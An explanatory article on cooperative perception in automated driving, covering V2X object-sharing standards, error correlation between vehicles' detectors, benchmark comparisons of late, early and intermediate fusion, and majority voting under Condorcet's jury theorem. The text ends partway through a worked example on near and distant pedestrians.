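# Combining perception judgements from several vehicles: when it beats one vehicle alone, and when shared errors cancel the gain

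## Perception in one vehicle and in a group

In cooperative perception, vehicles share perception data by radio with each other or with roadside units. Without it, an automated vehicle depends on its own perception stack, the sensors and software it uses to turn raw data into a list of the objects around it. A single stack has a limited range, cannot see through a parked van, and sometimes makes mistakes about objects in plain sight. Reports from nearby vehicles can help with both the limited view and the mistakes, though under different conditions. The vehicle that receives the reports and must decide whether to brake is called the ego vehicle.

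### One pedestrian, one stack

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing 40 metres ahead of a car. The car's cameras record the pedestrian as a patch of pixels, its radar as a faint echo, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as a small cluster of points. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2024) note in *Collaborative Perception for Connected and Autonomous Driving* that a single lidar frame in KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, holds around 100,000 points. A person at that distance may account for a few dozen of them, so the cluster is easy to miss.

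Software then reduces the data in steps. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve...* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2026) lists feature extraction, classification and tracking as the essential work at each sensor. Feature extraction, now mostly done by neural networks, picks out patterns such as edges and upright shapes. From these the software produces a detection, a claim that something is at a certain place. A detection is usually a bounding box with a position in three coordinates, a length, width and height, and a heading angle (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*). Classification adds a label and a confidence to the box, such as "pedestrian, 80%". Tracking links the box to boxes from earlier frames, often with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts where the object should be next and corrects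 the prediction with each new measurement. This gives a speed and an estimate of how uncertain the position and speed are.

Camera, lidar and radar can each deliver a list of this kind, and fusion software merges the lists. In the European Telecommunications Standards Institute's analysis of what it calls collective perception (ETSI, 2019), this software also adds new objects, updates known ones and removes those that new measurements no longer support. The planning software receives each object as one line in a list, such as "pedestrian, 80% confidence, 40 metres ahead, walking left at 1.3 metres a second". At some point a threshold turns the confidence into a yes or a no. The result is a judgement, meaning one vehicle's answer to a stated question about the scene, such as whether a pedestrian is on the crossing.

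Perception judgements can be wrong in several ways. A miss is a failure to report a real object, for example because its few dozen lidar points produce no detection, or one whose confidence is below the threshold. A false alarm is a report of an object that is not there, for instance when the system mistakes a reflection in a wet road for a person. A misclassification gives a real object the wrong class. It can be as dangerous as a miss, because if the system classifies a pedestrian as a signpost, the planner will not predict that she will walk. Lowering the detection threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, because the system reports more faint pedestrians and more reflections.

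The stack can also put an object in the wrong place. Guo and colleagues divide the area where the stack's box and the true box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover, and count a success only if the result is above a set value. If a pedestrian is on a crossing and the stack places them three metres off it, the stack has in practice both missed the pedestrian and raised a false alarm beside the crossing.

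### What vehicles can send each other

A vehicle can share data from three stages of its perception process. In early fusion, it sends raw sensor data, and the ego vehicle runs its perception software on the combined data. In intermediate fusion, it sends features, the arrays of numbers that its neural network has extracted from the raw data. In late fusion, it sends finished object lists or judgements.

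Sharing raw data preserves the most information but needs much more bandwidth than sharing lists of detected objects. If two cars each have too few lidar points on the pedestrian to detect her, the pooled points may still be enough, whereas the ego vehicle can't recover her from two object lists that both omit her. Sending ten KITTI frames a second, each with 100,000 points stored as four numbers of four bytes, takes 128 megabits a second for one lidar on one car, before compression and without any camera data. Sending twenty objects ten times a second, at an assumed 50 bytes each, takes 80 kilobits a second, or 1,600 times less. These figures are only illustrative, but raw data would need far more bandwidth under any reasonable assumptions.

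Features fall in between, and their size depends on the network and how much it compresses them. Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that intermediate fusion may give the best trade-off between accuracy and communication. However, the receiver must be able to interpret another car's features, which is a drawback for a mixed group of vehicles. Hu and colleagues describe the usual setup as every vehicle running an identical model. Cars from competing manufacturers will seldom do so, and cars that do will share the model's weaknesses.

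### Why the standards use object lists

ETSI in Europe and SAE International, an engineering association based in the United States, have both written message standards for sharing detected objects rather than raw sensor data. In its 2019 analysis, ETSI called the plain broadcasting of raw sensor data "not a viable solution" because the demands on data rate and transmission frequency are very high and grow with every sensor on the vehicle. It left room for senders to attach raw data in a later release if the channel can carry them. Mohammadisarab and colleagues likewise explain both standards by the strain that raw data and features would put on a limited radio spectrum. *Talk2DM* (2026), a work on digital maps for connected driving, gives the complexity of feature extraction as another reason why object-level sharing prevails. Sharing objects also has a practical advantage, because every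 receiver can interpret a position in metres, whereas raw data are specific to a type of sensor.

SAE International's standard J3224, *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), defines how vehicles and roadside units describe the objects they have detected. V2X, short for "vehicle-to-everything", refers to radio links between vehicles and anything else on or beside the road. One use of the standard is to report pedestrians and cyclists who carry no transmitter. Traffic Technology Today reported such broadcasts, from video and lidar sensors, at the University of Michigan's Mcity test site. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE VRU Standards Development*, a companion document on detection by roadside equipment, J3224/1, was due for publication in August 2026.

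The European counterpart, TS 103 324, is ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023). A car that follows it sends a message every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The message opens with a reference time and the sender's own position and orientation. It may go on to describe the sender's sensors and the area each one covers, and to mark regions where the actual view differs from the nominal one. Then come the objects, up to 255 of them by the count in *A Survey and Tutorial of Redundancy Mitigation for Vehicular Cooperative Perception* (2025). They largely determine the size of the message, as *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (2026) points out, and a sender whose list exceeds the radio's packet size has to split it over several messages. For the pedestrian on the crossing, an entry looks like this:

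| Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Object number | yes | stays the same while the sender tracks her, until the sender changes its own pseudonym |
| Measurement time | yes | offset from the message's reference time |
| Position | yes | coordinates, each with an accuracy at 95% confidence |
| Velocity, acceleration, orientation | no | with accuracies of the same kind |
| Size and age | no | bounding box; how long the sender has known the object |
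| Class | no | one or more classes, each with a confidence; the sum may not exceed 100% |
| Perception quality | no | a rating from 0 to 15 |
| Sensors used | no | reference to the sensor descriptions |

The perception quality in these messages is a weighted average of three ratings, for detection confidence, detection success and age, and ETSI recommends equal weights. The age rating reaches its maximum after 1.5 seconds, so a reflection that the perception stack steadily mistakes for an object for two seconds gets the maximum age rating. The perception quality is not the probability that the object exists, so a voting rule built on these messages needs to use it with care.

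An object's absence from a message is even harder to interpret, because under ETSI's default rules a sender does not include every object it detects in every message. It includes a pedestrian when it first detects her, and then includes all pedestrians, cyclists and animals again once any of them has gone unreported for half a second. It includes another car again only once that car has moved four metres, has changed its speed or direction enough, or has gone unreported for a second. A message without the pedestrian therefore does not mean that the sender judged the crossing empty. To work out whether it did, the ego vehicle has to remember earlier messages, check that the crossing lies inside the sender's sensor area, and trace lines of sight past the objects in between to see what they hide. SAE's approach is simpler here because its senders include every object they detect, as Mohammadisarab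 and colleagues note. ETSI permits this as an option.

### Coverage and second opinion

A van hides a crossing from the ego vehicle behind it. An oncoming car has a clear view of a pedestrian in front of the van and reports her. The ego vehicle gains coverage because it receives information about a place its own sensors cannot reach. Almost any sender with a clear view could provide this, including an old car with one camera, a roadside unit or even an exact copy of the ego vehicle, because the ego vehicle lacked only a line of sight. The report may be wrong, however, and the ego vehicle cannot check it with its own sensors.

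Without the van, all three cars approaching the crossing have a full view of it. A man walks across with a large board under his arm, and the ego vehicle misses him. The other two cars can only add their own judgements of a scene that the ego vehicle's sensors have already recorded. If the three stacks tend to fail on different people, one of the other cars will probably report him. But suppose all three run the same software, and its training data included few people carrying boards. Then none of the three lists includes him, and the ego vehicle has what looks like unanimous agreement that the road is clear. A shared blind spot is a kind of scene in which all the vehicles in the group fail together.

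In real traffic, one report can provide both coverage and a second opinion. For example, an oncoming car may see the man's legs below the board while the ego vehicle sees only the board. The distinction still matters to a builder, because coverage depends mostly on where the other vehicles are, while the value of a second opinion depends on how their errors relate to those of the ego vehicle.

ETSI claims both benefits in its specification. Messages extend awareness to road users without a transmitter, and several sources on one object allow data fusion, which "generally leads to lower uncertainty" about its class, size and movement. ETSI mentions independence only in the next remark, where it notes that a sufficient number of independent sources may help to identify manipulated or corrupted data. The same condition should apply to ordinary perception errors. Three cars that share a blind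 spot do not reduce the uncertainty about the man with the board, even if the fused confidence is high.

Getting second opinions also conflicts with saving bandwidth. When capacity runs short, ETSI advises stations that can use several radio channels to leave out the objects with the lowest "value of information", and most of the methods it suggests for computing that value give an object a lower value if other vehicles have recently reported it. This does little harm to coverage, since one report that arrives is enough. But it makes second opinions harder to gather, because the ego vehicle can't easily tell a car that detected the pedestrian and left her out of its message from a car that missed her. One of the suggested methods gives low priority to an object that another vehicle is viewing from a similar direction, which at least preserves reports from different angles.

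### Errors that fall on the same cases

We can tell whether two cars err together by counting the scenes in which both are wrong. In 1,000 imaginary scenes, a pedestrian is on the crossing, in full view of both car A and car B. Each car misses the pedestrian in 100 of them.

| | Car B right | Car B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A right** | 855 | 45 |
| **Car A wrong** | 45 | 55 |

In the table, both cars are wrong in 55 scenes. If their errors were independent, car B would fail in a tenth of the scenes where car A fails, the same as its overall error rate, and both would be wrong in 10 scenes, compared with 100 if they always failed in the same ones. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much two vehicles' errors overlap beyond chance, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Because the cars have the same error rate and 55 is halfway between 10 and 100, ρ is 0.5.

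Car A, the ego vehicle, has 100 misses. Car B has the right answer in 45 of them, but would have had it in 90 if the two cars' errors were independent. Car B's report could correct only those 45 misses, and only if car A lets the report override its own sensors. In the other 55 scenes, both cars give the same wrong answer.

Each car's average performance doesn't show how often the two cars fail together. Cars A and B are each right in 900 scenes whether they fail together 10, 55 or 100 times. To find ρ, a tester has to run both cars on the same scenes and record each car's answer for every scene. Scenes with an empty crossing need a separate table, because two cars may share few of their misses but most of their false alarms.

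## Comparing the group with one vehicle alone

A table of shared errors shows how many of the ego vehicle's mistakes another car's reports could correct, but not how many mistakes those reports add. A car that mistakes reflections for pedestrians will report them to the ego vehicle, which may then brake unnecessarily even though it had correctly judged the crossing empty. To show that a group is safer than one vehicle, a tester needs to count both the correctable and the added mistakes, using the same scenes and a fair baseline.

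### Setting up the comparison

The tester has to fix the question, the region and the time limit before the first run. For the crossing, the question is whether a pedestrian is on it, and the region might be the crossing plus a metre of pavement at each end. The time limit is the last moment when the car can still brake to a stop before the crossing. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 16 metres to stop, so with the crossing 40 metres away it has 24 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to reach its judgement. A correct answer after that counts as a miss. Sending messages by radio takes up part of that time. Hu and colleagues report average delays of up to 131 milliseconds for LTE-V2X, a cellular radio standard for vehicles, during which the car travels 1.8 metres.

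The tester also has to decide which objects count. In *CoST*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) count every vehicle that any connected vehicle or roadside unit detects, so a vehicle working alone loses points for cars hidden behind a van. That is reasonable in a test of coverage, but to measure how much other vehicles' judgements help with objects the ego vehicle can already see clearly, the tester has to repeat the count using only those objects.

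The baseline should be the best single stack available. Suppose car A misses 100 pedestrians and car C, which has a better lidar, misses 20. If A simply copies C's answers, it also misses 20. That is 80% fewer misses than A alone but no improvement on C alone, and fitting C's lidar to A might have achieved the same result without any radio. The group and the single vehicle should also use the same detection software. Wan, Keen and Vinel (2026), in *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction*, train each model once and then change only the merging step.

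The comparison counts three kinds of error. A corrected error is an ego-vehicle error that the group removes, an introduced error is one that the group adds, and an uncorrected error is an ego-vehicle error that remains. Suppose car A from the earlier example accepts every pedestrian that car B reports. Suppose also that, in 1,000 further scenes with an empty crossing, each car raises 30 false alarms, 10 of them in the same scenes as the other car's.

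| | Car A alone | Group | Corrected | Introduced | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses (1,000 scenes with a pedestrian) | 100 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| False alarms (1,000 empty scenes) | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| **All errors** | **130** | **105** | **45** | **20** | **85** |

The ego vehicle's errors are the corrected plus the uncorrected ones, and the group's errors are the uncorrected plus the introduced ones, so the net gain is corrected minus introduced, here 25. Reporting only that errors fell by 19% would leave out the 20 new false alarms. The net gain also depends on the mix of scenes. If the crossing were empty in 99 scenes out of 100, the same group would correct 45 misses in 100,000 scenes and introduce 1,980 false alarms.

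Most published results come as average precision (AP), which hides introduced errors in a similar way. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the system reports. Both change with the confidence threshold. Guo and colleagues take 11 levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and average the precision at each:

AP = (1/11) × [p(0) + p(0.1) + … + p(1)]

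Here p(r) is the highest precision that the system reaches at a recall of r or more. A system that finds only 80% of the objects, with no false alarms, scores 9/11, or 0.82. A system that finds all 100 objects in a test but adds 22 false boxes, spread evenly over all confidence levels, also scores 0.82. Two systems can therefore have the same score even though one risks collisions by missing objects and the other risks braking for objects that aren't there.

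### The Nanjing study

A September 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, a team led from Nanjing University, comes closest to a full account of these errors. They compare the ego vehicle's own boxes with the fused boxes in the same scene. They call an error "misleading" if the ego vehicle alone was right but the fused result is wrong, which is an introduced error. They call it "miscorrected" if the ego vehicle was wrong and the group did not correct it, which is an uncorrected error.

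Both groups contain the same three kinds of error, which makes six categories:

- In a missing error, no fused box touches the real object.
- In a localisation error, a fused box does touch it, but their overlap does not exceed the required value, here 0.5.
- In an additional detection error, a fused box touches no real object. This is a false alarm.

The study reports the errors that the group added and those it left in place, but not those it corrected. It also has no category for misclassification. Its printed definition of a localisation error also covers a car with one good fused box and a second, badly placed one, so failed matching may inflate the figure for localisation errors.

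The team ran offline tests on two datasets from CARLA, a driving simulator. OPV2V covers cooperation between vehicles, with more than 70 scenarios, 11,464 frames and 232,913 annotated vehicles. V2XSet also includes roadside units. They tested six fusion systems: one early, one late and four intermediate (F-Cooper, DiscoNet, AttFusion and V2X-ViT). On OPV2V, the groups had lidar only, cameras only, or a mix in which the ego vehicle's sensor varied at random. The baseline was a single vehicle with either a lidar or cameras.

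The table gives average errors per frame for late fusion and for the two other lidar systems that reached the same average precision.

| System and sensors | AP | False alarms: introduced / uncorrected | Misplaced: introduced / uncorrected | Missing: introduced / uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, all lidar | 0.96 | 1.1 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| Late fusion, all cameras | 0.73 | 2.5 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 4.0 | 0.0 / 0.6 |
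| Late fusion, mixed | 0.87 | 1.6 / 1.3 | 1.2 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 0.8 |
| Early fusion, all lidar | 0.96 | 0.0 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| V2X-ViT, all lidar | 0.96 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.3 |

Three systems score 0.96, but late fusion introduces 1.1 false alarms per frame, V2X-ViT 0.2 and early fusion none. The score can stay high because low-confidence false alarms rank below the detections of nearly all the real cars, so they barely lower it. They would still affect a planner that acts on every box.

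Guo and colleagues report that uncorrected errors outnumber introduced ones in most configurations. Adding up their published rates shows that this is true of all sixteen. In the camera groups, misplaced boxes make up the largest share of these uncorrected errors, which is consistent with the difficulty of judging distance from an image. When several cameras all misjudge distance, the fused box is still likely to be in the wrong place.

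Groups whose members all had the same type of sensor scored higher than a single vehicle with that sensor. Mixed groups scored higher than a single camera vehicle, but whether they beat a single lidar vehicle depended on the fusion system. A maker of lidar cars therefore can't assume that reports from camera cars will help, though a maker of camera cars has more reason to expect a benefit from a mixed group. In a separate test on V2XSet, where every member used lidar and the vehicle had one randomly chosen partner, partner vehicles helped more than roadside units under late and intermediate fusion, while roadside units helped more under early fusion. Both kinds of partner gave better results than one vehicle alone.

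### How late fusion merges the boxes

The study describes late fusion only as a function that combines the vehicles' results. *OPV2V* (2021), which introduced the dataset and which Guo and colleagues cite for late fusion, specifies the rule. Each car sends its boxes with confidence scores, and the ego vehicle applies non-maximum suppression to all the boxes. This standard procedure keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

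Suppose three cars report the same pedestrian with confidences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The ego vehicle keeps the 0.8 box and deletes the other two, so their agreement does not raise the confidence. If one car instead reports a reflection at 0.7 while the other two, with a clear view of the same spot, report nothing, the ego vehicle keeps the false box because no other box overlaps it. *Automated Driving Systems Data Acquisition and Processing Platform* (2022) states explicitly that, with two cars, a box with too little overlap is kept as an object that only one of them detected.

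The result is the union of the detections with the duplicates removed. This is a k-of-n rule with k equal to 1, because one report is enough to accept an object and missing reports don't count against it. *Cooperative Perception for 3D Object Detection in Driving Scenarios using Infrastructure Sensors* (2019) notes that overlapping boxes could instead be combined into one with higher confidence, but that this would need a new model of how boxes fuse. *MR3D-Net* (2024) lists other rules, including averages weighted by confidence, Kalman filters that treat received objects as extra measurements, and neural networks that take the received boxes as input. Averaging can improve the position of a box, but it isn't a vote on whether the object exists.

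The Nanjing figures look like what a union of the vehicles' detections would produce. Late fusion introduced almost no missing errors, since a union seldom discards anything the ego vehicle has found. With lidar, all the errors it introduced were false alarms, as were three quarters of the errors it failed to correct. A union cannot remove the ego vehicle's own false alarms, no matter how many other vehicles have a clear view of the empty spot.

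This kind of late fusion takes the union of the cars' reports, so it will find more objects even if every car sees a different part of the road and no object is reported twice. The gain therefore doesn't confirm the theorem that a majority of independent, mostly correct voters beats a single one, because the cars don't vote on each object.

Suppression can also introduce errors. If another car's box has higher confidence but is a metre off, it replaces a more accurate box from the ego vehicle. When two pedestrians walk close together, their boxes may overlap so much that suppression deletes one of them.

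### From perception errors to collisions

Guo and colleagues then tested four of the systems in a simulated self-driving car. From 32 routes in one CARLA town, they kept only those that the car completed without a violation when it had perfect perception, so that perception should account for any later failure. A new roadside unit appeared 12 metres ahead of the car every five seconds to act as its partner. Because the partners were roadside units, the results bear only indirectly on groups of vehicles.

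The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions. To simulate poor communication, the team either delayed the messages by 500 to 1,000 milliseconds or gave the partner a position and heading that were wrong by up to 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees. Collision rates are in brackets.

| System | Normal | Delay | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | 69.1 (36.8%) | unaffected | unaffected |
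| Early fusion | 77.1 (26.3%) | 72.9 (31.6%) | 64.2 (42.1%) |
| Late fusion | 78.9 (26.3%) | 71.2 (36.8%) | 74.3 (31.6%) |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 (31.6%) | 71.2 (31.6%) | 62.5 (42.1%) |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 (26.3%) | 65.1 (42.1%) | 77.2 (26.3%) |

All four systems beat the single vehicle when communication is good, but three of the eight results with poor communication fall below it, including one from V2X-ViT, the best system under normal conditions. The delays were several times longer than the average that Hu and colleagues give for LTE-V2X, so the delay column is closer to a stress test than to ordinary traffic. The collision rates are all consistent with five to eight collisions on 19 routes. If there were 19 routes, late fusion reduced the collisions from seven to five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

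Late fusion kept its score above the single vehicle's in both stress tests, apparently because it introduced few missing errors. It averaged 0.3 or fewer over the last ten seconds of each route, even with delay or pose error. When messages were late, early fusion's average rose from 2.8 to 21.7 on routes that ended in a violation. Stale raw data can hide an object that the ego vehicle would have found alone. A stale box mostly adds a false alarm where an object used to be, and late fusion's introduced false alarms did rise, from 13.5 to 47.8 on routes with a violation.

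Perception was 15.4% worse on average on routes that ended in a violation. The average precision of late fusion was 0.51 on those routes and 0.61 on the others. Both figures are far below the 0.96 from OPV2V, so a high benchmark score may not hold when the scenes and partners change. Uncorrected errors differed most between the two kinds of route. Late fusion left an average of 37.2 misplaced boxes uncorrected on routes with a violation and 11.6 on the others, but it introduced an average of 13.5 false alarms on both.

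A regression on all six categories linked only uncorrected localisation errors to violations under normal conditions, with each extra error raising the odds by 1.9% (p = 0.047). With pose error, the link was to introduced localisation errors, each raising the odds by 16.9% (p = 0.014). Both results are weak because, with six categories tested at once, one p-value below 0.05 can easily occur by chance. Busy junctions may also cause both more perception errors and more collisions. The sequence is clear in one reported case, where a pedestrian steps out from a hidden spot and the car receives this information from its partner and stops. In the same scene with a pose error, the system puts the pedestrian in the wrong place and the car brakes too late.

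### Results from real roads

Simulated sensor data is cleaner than real data, and the simulator gives each car's exact position. Four works from 2025 and 2026 compare a single vehicle with fusion on recordings from real traffic. V2V4Real was recorded with two cars in Ohio. DAIR-V2X and its extension DAIR-V2X-Seq pair one car with roadside sensors in Beijing. *UrbanIng-V2X* (Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues, 2025) uses two cars and up to three sensor poles at three junctions in Ingolstadt. The table gives average precision and the overlap a box needs to count as correct.

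| Dataset and source | Overlap | One vehicle | Late fusion | Intermediate fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real (Tang and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.416 | 0.550 | 0.645–0.710 |
| V2V4Real (Tang and colleagues) | 0.7 | 0.218 | 0.266 | 0.354–0.440 |
| DAIR-V2X (Tang and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.568 | 0.546–0.614 |
| DAIR-V2X (Tang and colleagues) | 0.7 | 0.466 | 0.403 | 0.388–0.473 |
| DAIR-V2X-Seq, cars (Wan and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.659 | – |
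| UrbanIng-V2X, all classes (Chandra Sekaran and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.225–0.255 |

Late fusion beats the single vehicle in four of the six rows and loses in two. On DAIR-V2X, the group is slightly ahead at an overlap threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7, which requires more accurate boxes, ten of the eleven cooperative systems score below the single vehicle. The exception is CoST, Tang and colleagues' own system, which also uses earlier frames. The group seems to find more cars but place them less accurately, which matters if the planner must determine whether a car is in its lane.

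Small disturbances can also make late fusion less accurate than one vehicle alone. On V2V4Real, with a delay of 100 milliseconds and slight errors in position and heading, *mmCooper* (2025) reports an average precision at an overlap of 0.5 of 0.399 for late fusion, 0.435 for one vehicle and 0.492 for intermediate fusion. The delay is shorter than the LTE-V2X average that Hu and colleagues cite, so this setting is closer to everyday conditions than the Nanjing stress test.

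Late fusion did worst on UrbanIng-V2X. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues take its low score as a sign that the object lists from different vehicles and poles were hard to match. Extra false alarms from any member of the group would also lower the score, and the published figures don't separate the two causes. The models were trained on two junctions and tested on a third. One intermediate system averaged 0.382 at familiar junctions and 0.242 at new ones, a drop larger than the best fusion system's gain over the single vehicle. The source of the training data therefore matters when judging a claimed improvement.

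The intermediate systems score higher nearly everywhere, but a mixed fleet may not get these gains. *SimBEV2X* (2026) reports that performance drops sharply when the vehicles' feature networks differ.

The size of the gain in the DAIR-V2X-Seq result also depends on the baseline. The fused score for cars, 0.659, is 0.038 above the score of the vehicle alone but only 0.024 above the roadside unit's 0.635. In tracking, the vehicle alone scored 58.3 on a 100-point measure, while the roadside unit and the group both scored 78.2. Wan and colleagues warn that some of the gains over the roadside unit are no larger than the variation between runs.

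### Hidden objects or objects in plain view

We can't tell from any of these scores alone whether the group saw more of the road or judged the same road better. Comparing results by distance gives a first indication, and Tang and colleagues break theirs down by distance from the ego vehicle, here at an overlap of 0.5.

| | 0–30 m | 30–50 m | 50–100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real, one vehicle | 0.655 | 0.298 | 0.089 |
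| V2V4Real, late fusion | 0.734 | 0.437 | 0.363 |
| DAIR-V2X, one vehicle | 0.665 | 0.583 | 0.389 |
| DAIR-V2X, late fusion | 0.634 | 0.546 | 0.530 |

On V2V4Real, late fusion quadruples the score beyond 50 metres, where the lone vehicle finds very little, and adds much less at closer range. On DAIR-V2X, it lowers the score up to 50 metres and raises it only beyond that distance. We would expect this pattern if most of the gain comes from coverage. Distance is an imperfect guide to what one vehicle can see, though, since a van can hide a car 10 metres away and a car at 70 metres may be in full view.

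Wan and colleagues divide the objects by visibility instead. For cars labelled fully visible, recall fell from 67.7% with the vehicle alone to 62.9% with late fusion. It rose from 64.9% to 75.5% for partly visible cars, and from 52.3% to 91.0% for cars labelled fully invisible. The gain for cars came entirely from those that were not fully visible to the ego vehicle. One likely reason for the loss among visible cars is that the merging rule, non-maximum suppression, let a confident but slightly misplaced roadside box replace a better one from the vehicle. The labels are rough, though, since the vehicle alone found 52.3% of the "fully invisible" cars and must have had some view of them.

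Recall for pedestrians rose in every visibility group, but the figures are inconsistent, so they don't clearly show that second opinions helped as well. Late fusion here only selects from existing boxes, so it can't find a pedestrian that both sources missed, and its recall can't exceed the sum of the two separate recalls. For partly visible pedestrians, the vehicle reached 41.9% and the roadside unit 12.1%, which limits late fusion to 54.0%, yet its reported recall was 70.6% even before any correction of the relative position. Something besides the merging must differ between these results, perhaps the confidence threshold or the set of pedestrians counted. Average precision for pedestrians rose much less, from 0.357 to 0.396.

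There is little evidence on objects that both vehicles can see. The closest is *CoVeRaP* (2025), which uses two radars that view the same vehicle from the rear and from the side. Merging the two lists of boxes improved detection over one view, and merging features improved it further, especially when the boxes had to fit closely. Because the two views were very different, they were unlikely to produce the same errors. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (Sarlak, Amin and Razi, 2025) chooses partner vehicles largely by how far they extend the ego vehicle's view, so probably little of its gain of about 10% in simulated pedestrian detection comes from combining judgements of the same pedestrian.

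Even within one dataset, an overall average can hide where sharing helps and where it doesn't. *You Share Beliefs, I Adapt* (2025) shows a scene where most objects are on the ego vehicle's side and the messages change nothing. In another scene, most objects are near the other vehicles, and an ego vehicle that can't use their data misses many of them. *Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2025) found that most studies still use measures designed for one vehicle. It lists two that fit a group better. One is the recall for objects that the ego vehicle can't see but the group can find. The other is the gain from each additional vehicle, which tends to shrink as the group grows.

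Recall is easy to divide by visibility because every real object is either in the ego vehicle's view or not. Wan and colleagues don't divide precision this way because a false alarm corresponds to no real object. A tester can still divide it by recording where each false alarm appears. If the ego vehicle had a clear view of that spot, the false alarm counts against the benefit of second opinions, which includes the misses that other cars corrected there. If the spot is behind the van, the false alarm counts against the benefit of added coverage.

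## The gain when errors are independent

Sarlak and colleagues name majority voting as one way to merge detections, but their late-fusion tests keep whichever box has the better overlap, the ego vehicle's or the helper's. We therefore can't infer from their results what a vote on each object would achieve. Testers normally measure overlap against the true box, which a car on the road does not have.

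We can calculate what a vote would achieve in the best case, where every vehicle has a clear view of the same spot and their errors are independent. In a real group, vehicles share some errors, which reduces the gain. But even with independent errors, a vote can do worse than a single vehicle.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority of jurors is to reach the right verdict. His theorem has three assumptions:

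- There are two possible answers, and one of them is right.
- Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.
- The voters' errors are independent.

Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For an odd number of vehicles n, which rules out ties, the probability of a correct majority is

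P(n) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j vehicles out of n, and each term is the probability that exactly j vehicles are right. Suppose three vehicles are each right in 90% of cases. All three are right in 72.9% of cases (0.9³), and exactly two are right in 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The majority is therefore right in 97.2% of cases and wrong in 2.8%, compared with 10% for one vehicle. With five vehicles, the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases.

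Counting the errors that the vote corrects and introduces gives the same result. In 1,000 scenes, the ego vehicle is wrong in 100. Both other cars are right in 81 of these, so the vote corrects 81 errors and leaves 19. In the 900 scenes where the ego vehicle is right, both other cars are wrong in 9 and outvote it. The group is therefore wrong in 19 + 9 = 28 scenes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares independent votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. The more often we toss it, the closer the share of correct tosses gets to p, the probability that any one toss is correct. If p is above one half, the majority of a large group will almost certainly be right.

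This explains why very large groups are almost always right, but not why each enlargement helps. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the second point by adding two voters at a time. Two new votes can change the outcome only if the old group was split by a single vote. When a group of three cars grows to five, this can happen in two ways:

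- The three cars were wrong by one vote, which happens in 2.7% of cases, and both new cars are right, which has a probability of 81%. This corrects the majority in 2.19% of all cases.
- The three cars were right by one vote, which happens in 24.3% of cases, and both new cars are wrong, which has a probability of 1%. This spoils the majority in 0.24% of all cases.

The error therefore falls by 1.94 percentage points, from 2.8% to about 0.9%. For any odd group of n = 2m + 1 voters, the gain from two more is

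P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) × (2p − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative. Enlarging the group therefore always helps if p is above one half, though by less each time, and always does harm if p is below one half.

| Vehicles | Majority right if each is right 90% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% |
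| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% |

### When each vehicle usually misses

The last column could describe a pedestrian so far away that each car detects her only 40% of the time. A majority of five then detects her in about 32% of cases, so an ego vehicle that followed the vote would detect her less often than it would alone. At least one of the five cars still detects her in about 92% of cases (1 − 0.6⁵), but the majority rule misses her in most of these because it requires three detections.

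A detection rate of 40% is plausible, since Wan and colleagues' single vehicle did only slightly better with partly visible pedestrians. Results by distance are usually reported as average precision, which is not a detection rate but still shows how much performance can vary within one test. In *Foundation4D* (2026), the average over five main classes falls from 52% within 64 metres to 11% between 108 and 200 metres. Distance isn't always the main difficulty, however. In *Class-Adaptive Cooperative Perception for Multi-Class LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in V2X Systems* (2026), average precision for pedestrians stays at roughly 10–16% at all distances, because a person reflects few lidar points even close to the sensor.

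A good overall detection rate can hide such cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pedestrians are near and 100 are distant, and each car detects 95% of the near ones and 40% of the distant ones. Each car's overall detection rate is then 89.5%, well above one half.

| | Near pedestrians missed (of 900) | Distant pedestrians missed (of 100) | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car | 45 | 60 | 89.5% |
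| Majority of three | 7 | 65 | 92.9% |
| Majority of five | 1 | 68 | 93.1% |
| Majority of seven | 0 | 71 | 92.9% |

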